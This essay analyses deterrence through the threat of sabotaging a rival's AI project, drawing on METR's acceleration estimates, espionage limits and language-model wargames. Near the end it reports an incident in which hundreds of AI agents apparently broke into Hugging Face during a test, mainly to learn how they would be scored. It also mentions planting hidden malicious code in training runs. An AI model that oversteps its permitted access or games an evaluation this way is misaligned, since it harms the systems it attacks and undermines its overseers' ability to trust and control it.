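In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic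 measured.

Claude also did much of the measuring. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 pieces of work, a second investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third rated the AI's contribution (Vlădescu, 2026, *Inteligența artificială își face urmașii*). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow.

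On this index, Anthropic has not begun a recursion. But in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, while Hendrycks's example of a red line involves only thousands. Anthropic already runs enough agents to cross the threshold, and stays below it only because people still direct and supervise the work, which a satellite photograph cannot show.

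The share of work that AI leads does not measure how fast research is going. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate of just under two and a factor above two considered plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning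 threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Their main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

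Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered the polls quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already found, in a review of the February report, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

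Other measures are hard to compare with these. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In June METR said that its newer time-horizon figures were not robust. Even a government that knew all these numbers would have no way to combine a share of work, a rate of progress and a length of task into an estimate of how close a developer was to recursion.

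Insiders can tell that a full recursion has not begun at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, and Anthropic's index also shows no fully autonomous work. Insiders are much less sure how fast the company is approaching a full recursion, which a rival that must act before one is complete also needs to know.

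A rival relying on public documents would know still less. METR thought the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR reached a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

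Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, but it is a problem for MAIM, because the evidence that would best show a rival how close a company is to recursion might also help the rival achieve it.

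### Watching a project from abroad

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with poor visibility into a rival's AI development can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on spies alone. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a recursion unless it can tell when one is happening, but it needs inspections to tell, and it gets inspections only if the threat works.

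Suppose Beijing demands to inspect American laboratories and threatens to sabotage any recursion it finds. If Washington refuses, Beijing must either attack without knowing whether a recursion exists or let the matter drop. It could avoid this choice by threatening to punish the refusal itself, which is easy to observe. Abecassis considers such threats, which would have to extend to assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. He calls them apparently unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist blackmail. Any information a state gave up under such pressure would also need careful checking.

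His objection would be decisive if spying revealed nothing. But a rough threat based on ordinary espionage might win limited access, which could support a more precise threat later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says visibility is probably high now because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Rivals can therefore break the circle, but their first threats would be based on the poorest information.

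Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons why rivals might have poor information about each other's AI progress. One is that spying and satellite images tend to cover chips, datacentres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. METR's study provides a stronger example. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival who tracked only the company's computing power would probably have missed the acceleration.

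Counting chips can also cause unnecessary alarm. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service.

He also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts understood what had happened. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days, espionage would be far too slow to help.

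Research is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. China may still find it easier to monitor its rival, because American companies have lax security and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens more closely. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which the United States can then examine. Neither government can be sure how much the other sees, so a country that stops short of the threshold cannot be sure that its rival will notice.

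Spying can also make relations worse. An agent who checks whether a rival is near superintelligence can also steal its research, and the victim cannot tell which the agent came to do. The victim will probably tighten its security, and may spread false information to make its project look less advanced. Khrushchev benefited when others believed in missiles he did not have, but a state under MAIM benefits from seeming weaker than it is, so its rival has reason to distrust reassuring evidence. Alarming evidence may be misleading too, because companies that want investors have an incentive to exaggerate their progress.

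Arnold fears that these doubts could start a pre-emptive spiral, in which a state expects its rival to attack because the rival thinks the state is close to superintelligence, and so the state attacks first. In Schelling's simplest model, fears about fears did not add to the danger because both sides knew how large the basic danger was, but with AI nobody knows that.

### How often would an alarm be right?

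Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of the projects a government watches are heading for a recursion, and that its agencies raise an alarm about 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About 70 per cent of the alarms would then be false.

In 1,000 such cases, 50 projects would be dangerous and 950 harmless. The agencies would raise alarms about 40 of the dangerous projects and 95 of the harmless ones, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be correct. They would miss the other ten dangerous projects.

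The table keeps the detection rate at 80 per cent. Catching every dangerous project would raise the share of correct alarms only from 30 to 34 per cent. Flagging fewer harmless projects helps much more, as does monitoring a group with a higher share of dangerous projects.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | Correct alarms if 10% of harmless projects cause one | Correct alarms if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
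| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |

In the earlier example of preventive sabotage, a government gained from covert sabotage once the probability of danger passed 5 per cent, and from a missile strike once it passed 50 per cent. An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time therefore justifies covert sabotage but not a missile strike. A government that followed this rule would be acting sensibly by its own standards, even though seven in ten of its targets would be harmless.

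The first column of the table also creates a problem of higher-order belief. Two analysts who see the same evidence will reach different conclusions if one began by thinking that 1 per cent of projects were dangerous and the other 20 per cent. Even if the rival government publishes a precise red line, a builder that wants to know what it can safely do has to guess which analyst advises that government.

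When the Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in 1983, officers learned that it was wrong because none arrived. But if a state wrecks an AI project, nobody finds out what the project would have become. The state can go on believing that the attack was necessary, and it has little chance to discover how often its alarms are false. A real agency would struggle to estimate the 10 per cent in the example.

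### Can a vague line still work?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that MAIM needs precise red lines. They agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would leave rivals unsure what to expect. But they think a state would be clearly justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AIs that was designing its successors without human help, and that states could work out less obvious cases over time.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to have that time. They say that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, whereas Abecassis worried that a recursion could take only days or weeks. If they are right, a government can check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose it runs a second, independent test with the same error rates on the 135 projects that caused an alarm. The test would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous projects and about 9 or 10 of the 95 harmless ones, so about 77 per cent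 of the projects flagged twice would be dangerous. That would be enough to justify even a missile strike in the earlier example.

A slow recursion makes the false-alarm problem less serious but does not solve it. The two tests have to be independent, and a satellite photograph of a datacentre and an estimate of its electricity use are partly the same evidence. Both would mislead an analyst about a harmless cloud service. The check may also take too long. METR needed eleven weeks to reach an estimate between 1.3 and 3, and it had the company's cooperation, which a foreign agency would not have.

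They also suggest dialogue, in which states could begin with a loose threshold and explain to each other, as AI develops, how they would respond to particular advances. This would help states meet Abecassis's requirement that they communicate their lines, which would probably need regular revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its own threshold for automated research in 2026, even though it had full access to its laboratories.

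Talking does much less to make a line easier to monitor. A government would say its project was harmless whether or not it was secretly running a recursion. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, talk carries information because some governments prefer to send a hostile message, but hardly any government would want to send a message that invited sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept the general point, since they describe transparency and verification as prerequisites for enforcing finer restrictions. Dialogue reduces false alarms only if the parties can check what they are told.

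Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, a mild early response can itself show that the builder has crossed a line. But with the error rates above, 95 of every 135 such responses would hit builders whose projects were harmless. These builders would misjudge where the line was, or conclude that their rival would attack them whatever they did.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions if it protected its project against further sabotage and refused to negotiate. But an innocent rival sabotaged because of a false alarm would also protect its datacentres, and might well be too angry to negotiate, so its reaction would look like that of a guilty one.

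This objection applies least to early responses that are open and easy to reverse. A private protest or a request for an explanation does little harm if the alarm is false, and it lets an innocent government offer evidence. Covert sabotage does more damage, and its victim does not know whom to answer.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity by comparing MAIM with law, and with the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack, which no rival has tested. Laws often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and people still adjust their behaviour. They point out that tax law, which largely avoids such standards, is particularly fragile.

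These examples show that a standard can be useful without being precise. But a court decides after the event, hears both sides and publishes rulings that help others predict later decisions. Under MAIM, a rival would act as accuser, judge and enforcer, often on secret evidence. In the cyber example, everyone would know if the American power grid had failed, even if nobody knew in advance how Washington would respond, whereas a recursion might leave no outward sign. Ambiguity about the threshold can make a builder cautious, but if rivals can't tell whether anyone has crossed it, they will still attack harmless projects and leave some dangerous ones alone.

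Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. In that case, they say, better transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, and suggests placing them at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. States could monitor either more easily than the degree of human supervision inside a laboratory, so they would make fewer mistakes about whether a rival had crossed the line. But many of the projects stopped by such a line would never have led to a recursion, and Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

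## Would a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project be believed?

Even if rivals could agree on a threshold and see when somebody crossed it, a threat of sabotage would deter only a builder who expected the sabotage to happen and to work. The inequality from the nuclear case shows how confident that builder would have to be.

### How sure must the builder be?

Suppose a state would gain 100 (*G*) by winning the race to superintelligence and lose 20 (*L*) if a rival wrecked its project. The threat then deters the state only if it puts the chance of successful sabotage above 100/120, or about 83 per cent. In the earlier nuclear example, the threshold was only about 1 per cent.

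This calculation assumes that stopping costs nothing, which ignores the objection of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. If stopping costs *C*, the threat deters only if

*p* > (*G* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*).

When *C* equals *L*, the right-hand side is 1, so no probability of sabotage is high enough to deter the builder. Even a builder certain of sabotage would be no worse off for trying.

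| Loss if sabotaged (*L*) | Cost of stopping (*C*) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 83% |
| 20 | 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 20 | None is enough |
| 100 | 20 | 60% |
| 100 | 5 | 53% |

The RAND objection is strongest if stopping is as bad for a state as being sabotaged. Stopping may be less bad, because a state that stops keeps its datacentres and staff and can go on using its existing models. But it may also be far worse if the rival carries on, because the state that stopped may then have to live with the rival's superintelligence, which MAIM's proponents regard as a threat to survival. *C* therefore depends heavily on whether the state making the threat also holds back.

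Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), thinks the threat would probably be believed. He takes the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. He expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. He adds that Washington could attribute the decision to its own safety worries, which would make slowing down less humiliating.

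A defender of MAIM can also reply that the threatening state could raise *L* by threatening targets beyond the AI project. In the table, raising *L* from 20 to 100 turns a hopeless threat into one that needs a 60 per cent chance of success. But these wider threats also increase the danger of war. Writing for MIRI, Abecassis points out that they replace denial with punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate. They are also harder to believe, because a state that attacked power stations or ports would have more to fear from the response.

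Demanding less lowers *C*. For example, a rival might accept every use of AI except fully automated research. But this brings back the breakout problem, because a builder who stops just short of that line keeps nearly everything needed to cross it later. With *L* still at 20, cutting *C* from 20 to 5 also leaves the required chance at 88 per cent, so partial restraint makes deterrence possible in this example only if the builder is almost sure that sabotage would succeed.

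### Would sabotage stop a project or delay it?

The inequality treats sabotage as either succeeding or failing, but an attack may only slow a project down. If the builder expects to keep some of the prize after an attack, the threat deters much less. In the first example, if a sabotaged project still delivered a fifth of its original value, the builder would gain 20 and lose 20, breaking even. A builder who expected to keep more than a fifth would go ahead even if sabotage were certain.

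Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a rival's AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware have also had limited reach. According to his essay for MIRI, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and operators who spotted it could switch off the power before it spread.

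Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This would matter less if the attacker needed to stop only one leading project. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest projects are few and vulnerable, and Delaney agrees that computing power is currently very centralised. But a builder that loses its biggest datacentre can move the work to smaller ones, and if a country has several leading companies, the attacker has to stop several projects.

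A delay matters less to a builder with a larger lead. Losing six months would let a rival three months behind overtake the builder, but it would hardly affect a builder with a five-year lead. Sabotage is therefore a better threat in a close race than against a builder that is far ahead, even though rivals have the most reason to fear that builder.

One form of sabotage might work without damaging anything. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. Washington might then hesitate to trust its own models with the military tasks that would give it a decisive advantage. But the claim would be very easy to make, so American officials would have reason to doubt it and might get used to ignoring it.

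### Would a rival dare to attack?

To judge a threat of sabotage, an AI builder has to multiply the chance that an attack would stop its project by the chance that the rival would dare to launch it. More severe attacks are more likely to work, but the rival is less likely to launch them. The numbers below are invented.

| Response | Chance the rival tries it | Chance it stops the project | Chance of both |
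|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Open cyberattack | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Missile strike | 15% | 80% | 12% |

No single response comes close to 83 per cent. A rival that was willing to try all three, with independent chances at each step, would stop the project about 45 per cent of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a rival that has already tried two kinds of attack is probably determined enough to try a third. Abecassis and Delaney both think that climbing the ladder step by step could convince a builder that the rival is serious. It would also give the builder time to strengthen its defences. (A missile strike would cost the builder more than 20 as well, so the builder would not need to think it as likely.)

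Fear of escalation is the main reason to doubt that a rival would carry out its threat. Nuclear-armed rivals have avoided major direct wars with each other, and missile strikes on American soil would break with that record. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on it as the start of a larger attack. American officials may also discount Chinese warnings, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

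Threats of smaller attacks are easier to believe. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure in advance where the limit lies. Cyberattacks between rivals are already routine. Mueller thinks a few physical strikes with low casualties would not be enough to cripple the large American AI industry. So the attacks a rival would be most willing to carry out are probably too weak to stop the project.

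A state losing the race has less to fear from retaliation in kind. Mueller and his two RAND colleagues compared it to a chess player happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China's AI projects were worth much less than America's, an American threat to wreck them in return would do little to discourage Chinese sabotage. This makes the weaker side's threat more credible and gives the stronger side a reason to threaten a harsher response. Delaney suggests that Russia may have even more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

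China may not want to sabotage American AI projects. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and rely on putting them to use faster. Sabotage would damage research that China hoped to exploit. Mueller also notes that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control a powerful AI built by a private company.

### What if there is less to win?

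Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. Fearon disputes this in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, citing North Korea. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, China's or South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. A nuclear power that lost the AI race might be poorer and still be safe from conquest. Even against a near-perfect missile defence, it could retaliate in other ways, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* similarly argues that American nuclear deterrence keeps China's pursuit of AI dominance from being an existential threat to the United States.

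Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment of victory. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances that reach some fields long before others. He also expects new discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing before they change the balance of power.

Fearon's argument about invasion is persuasive, but invasion is only part of what MAIM's proponents fear. He admits he does not know what a state could do against an AI that could brainwash or extort its leaders. A nuclear arsenal also does not deter an AI system that nobody controls, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own.

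Lower stakes would make the builder easier to deter, because it would be giving up less, but they would also make the threat less believable, because the rival would have less to prevent. Suppose that the rival loses whatever the builder gains, and that sabotage works 80 per cent of the time. The rival loses 40 by attacking, whether or not the attack works, and the builder loses a further 20 if it does. The rival will attack only if the stakes are above 50, since the attack must prevent an average loss of more than 40. The builder will hold back only if the stakes are below 80, even if stopping does it no harm beyond the forgone gain. The threat is therefore both believable and sufficient only when the stakes are between 50 and 80.

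A harsher attack, in which the saboteur would lose 400 and the builder 500, would work for stakes between 500 and 2,000. An escalation ladder could therefore cover a wide range of stakes if the rivals roughly agreed on how high the stakes were. If the builder thinks the stakes are 1,000 and its rival thinks they are 100, the rival will consider only the milder attack, and the builder will ignore the threat.

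A builder is also easier to deter if it fears losing control of its own project. If a successful project has a 30 per cent chance of escaping control, with a loss of 100 to the builder, and otherwise brings a gain of 100, the average gain is only 40. The chance of sabotage needed to deter the builder then falls from 83 to 67 per cent. Governments that take the loss of control seriously may also need less deterring in the first place.

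### Can a state show that it is able to sabotage?

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents wrote that the United States must make its threat clear for deterrence to work. A government can announce where its line is and that it intends to enforce it, but proving that it has the means is harder if those means depend on secrecy. A state can test a nuclear missile publicly without helping anyone stop it, but if it shows that it can break into a rival's datacentre through a software flaw, the rival will fix the flaw.

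A government that reveals a secret capability may frighten its rival into caution, but it also lets the rival prepare countermeasures. In "Conceal or Reveal?" (*International Security*, 2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that revealing makes more sense when the rival cannot easily counter the capability, or when the government has another way to do the same job. Covert access to an AI laboratory is usually easy to counter once revealed, because the laboratory can fix the software flaw that allowed it.

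Suppose that a state has ten hidden ways into a rival's project, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping it. Together they would stop the project about 89 per cent of the time, enough to meet the 83 per cent requirement, but the builder does not know about them and goes ahead. If the state reveals one to prove its skill, and the builder then searches its systems and closes six, the builder will believe the threat, but the remaining four would stop the project only 59 per cent of the time, which is too low to deter it.

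A state could show general skill at sabotage without exposing its current methods by revealing an old operation whose methods no longer work. A cautious builder might then assume that the state had newer ones. Missiles don't require this kind of proof because everyone can see them, but a missile strike is the step a state is least likely to take.

### Who did it?

Doubt about who carried out an attack has mixed effects on MAIM. It makes sabotage safer for the attacker, so the builder has more reason to expect it. It also weakens the builder's threats of retaliation and may lead the builder to punish the wrong country. Mueller points out that nobody could bomb American datacentres anonymously, while attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

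"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky (*American Political Science Review*, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only uncertain evidence about which of them is responsible for an attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others are then less likely to be punished, so they become more aggressive too.

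If two attackers are equally likely to strike and there is no other evidence, each has a 50 per cent chance of being responsible for a given attack. If the first becomes three times as active as the second, the chance that the second is responsible falls to 25 per cent, and a defender who retaliates only when fairly sure will not retaliate against the second. In an AI race, Russia might sabotage an American AI project when Washington already blamed China for everything that went wrong.

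In the model, deterrence improves if the defender raises fewer false alarms, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if their source is hard to identify. Deterrence can also weaken if the defender insists on too much certainty before it responds.

An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take to identify an attacker. Between 11 and 13 July, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test, had probably carried out the attack. METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

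Neither investigation was about conflict between states, so any lesson for MAIM is an inference. Identifying the probable source took a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI could search its own records and was willing to publish its findings. A hostile government would not help its victim in either way. A state whose datacentre failed during a crisis might therefore have to choose a response before it knew whether a rival government, a criminal group or an AI system acting without orders was to blame. An attacker could also pretend that its sabotage was an AI accident, and that excuse would be easier to believe after July 2026.

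### What do the strikes on Iran suggest?

Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for acting early. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks leave little doubt that governments will sometimes use open force to stop a rival from developing a technology they fear.

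They are much weaker evidence that expecting such attacks deters a country. Iran had already suffered Stuxnet and the killing of several of its nuclear scientists, but it kept enriching uranium. In terms of the inequality, Iranian leaders may have thought they could survive an attack and rebuild, or that giving up enrichment would be as bad for them as losing it in an attack.

Estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program also differ. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but carrying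 out the threat in Iran deprived the attackers of much of the visibility they already had.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck the Amazon datacentres in the Emirates the next day, so countries that had not attacked it suffered some of the consequences.

Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and an American government that bombed Fordow might still hesitate to bomb a datacentre in China.

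### How likely is an attack?

Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this happens.

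He describes the three claims as "largely independent", but multiplying their probabilities does not require independence, because each later figure already assumes that the earlier claims are true. Independence would matter if he had estimated each claim separately. For example, the conditions that make China desperate enough to attack might also make Washington more willing to compromise, and the combined probability would then be higher than the product of the separate ones.

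The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising all three estimates by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 15 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down (70 per cent times 60 per cent times 40 per cent). Delaney does not say how likely war would be in that case.

Delaney's second claim also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's proponents most want, which is that Washington expects sabotage and never races. The claim holds only if attacks actually delay American AI, so in that case it would be false even though deterrence had worked. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race for this reason, but his 25 per cent is mostly an estimate of how often coercion would work after an attack, so it is a poor guide to how often the threat alone would be enough.

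Researchers at RAND have generally been sceptical that AI will cause a major war. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues titled their 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Mueller gives part of the reasoning in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. For an AI race to cause a war, it would have to give leaders a new motive for force, and deterrence would also have to fail. Wars between states have been rare, and leaders seldom start one when they know the risks are large. Mueller sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

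This optimism is compatible with Delaney's figures, which imply a 42 per cent chance of an effective Chinese attack, because his definition of an attack includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Mueller himself thinks limited attacks are harder to deter than major wars. Small attacks can also escalate. He warns governments not to try to secretly sabotage a serious rival unless they are ready for the rival to find out.

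The leading state could also threaten peace. Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash, notes that a state that had already built a very powerful AI might attack its rivals to keep them from catching up. MAIM's threats are meant to deter a leader that is still building such an AI, and would do little to restrain one that has finished and thinks it is safe from retaliation.

### What can simulated crises show?

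No government has yet openly threatened to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, so some researchers use games to explore what might happen. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes in his MIRI essay, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in any game, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. The players' choices also depend on what the organisers assume about how well sabotage works, so the exercises are better evidence of how people respond to delays than of whether real attacks would cause only delays.

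In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

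Threats seldom produced restraint. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as the use of nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne also reports a "credibility trap", in which believed threats speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. If the same happened between governments, making the threat of sabotage more believable could lead to a clash sooner.

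The evidence for this trap is thin. It comes from three games, one per model, so we can't separate the effect of credibility from the habits of each model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two copies of Gemini trusted each other least and crossed the threshold fastest, on turn 1.

The effect of deadlines may be more relevant to an AI race. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear signalling to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and it won three-quarters of its games. A state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage on a certain date is in a similar position, since waiting guarantees defeat. But Payne built the deadlines into particular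 scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation as well. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, although fighting wore down both sides' forces. Some prompts told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Leaders in a real crisis would have no such scoring system and could lose their own lives. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. His games were about territory and nuclear weapons, and none tested a threat to sabotage an AI project.

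## What could make AI deterrence clearer, or less dependent on clarity?

Governments could try to make threats of sabotage easier to understand by declaring how they would respond, agreeing on limits that outsiders can check, and talking during a crisis. They could also make peace depend less on such understanding by protecting their AI projects against attack or giving rivals less reason to attack them. Even protection works only if a rival knows or believes something about it. Any of these measures can backfire.

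### Declared ladders and checkable limits

A government could publish its escalation ladder, so that a builder whose datacentre failed would be less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. This would work only if the builder believed the government would keep to the ladder.

Publishing an escalation ladder also lets a builder work out whether a violation is worth the response. If the builder would gain 30 from a forbidden experiment and lose 20 from the declared response, it will run the experiment, though it might have held back if it had feared something worse. Publication also fits badly with covert sabotage, because once a government has announced that it wrecks dangerous projects, builders may blame it for every unexplained fire or software fault.

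The ladder also needs a threshold that outsiders can check, such as the limit on computing power in datacentres that Abecassis suggested. To enforce such a threshold, a rival has to know how many advanced chips a country has and what it uses them for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the owner would keep records that could prove to an inspector how it had trained that model. Shavit wanted inspectors to detect large forbidden training runs without learning the owner's secrets.

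Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a state uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. But inspectors can't find undeclared chips by sampling declared ones, so Shavit's scheme also tracks chips through the supply chain. A state that had already built up a secret stock could still pass every inspection, and the inspections would do harm by making its rival wrongly confident.

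Limits on computing power also go out of date. Suppose a dangerous project needs eight times the permitted amount today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After three years, the project fits within the limit. Each government may know that the other is complying, but compliance no longer makes them safe. They would have to keep lowering the limit, which would forbid more and more harmless work.

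### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have taken more modest first steps. In remarks republished by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York. After a summit in Washington that week, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

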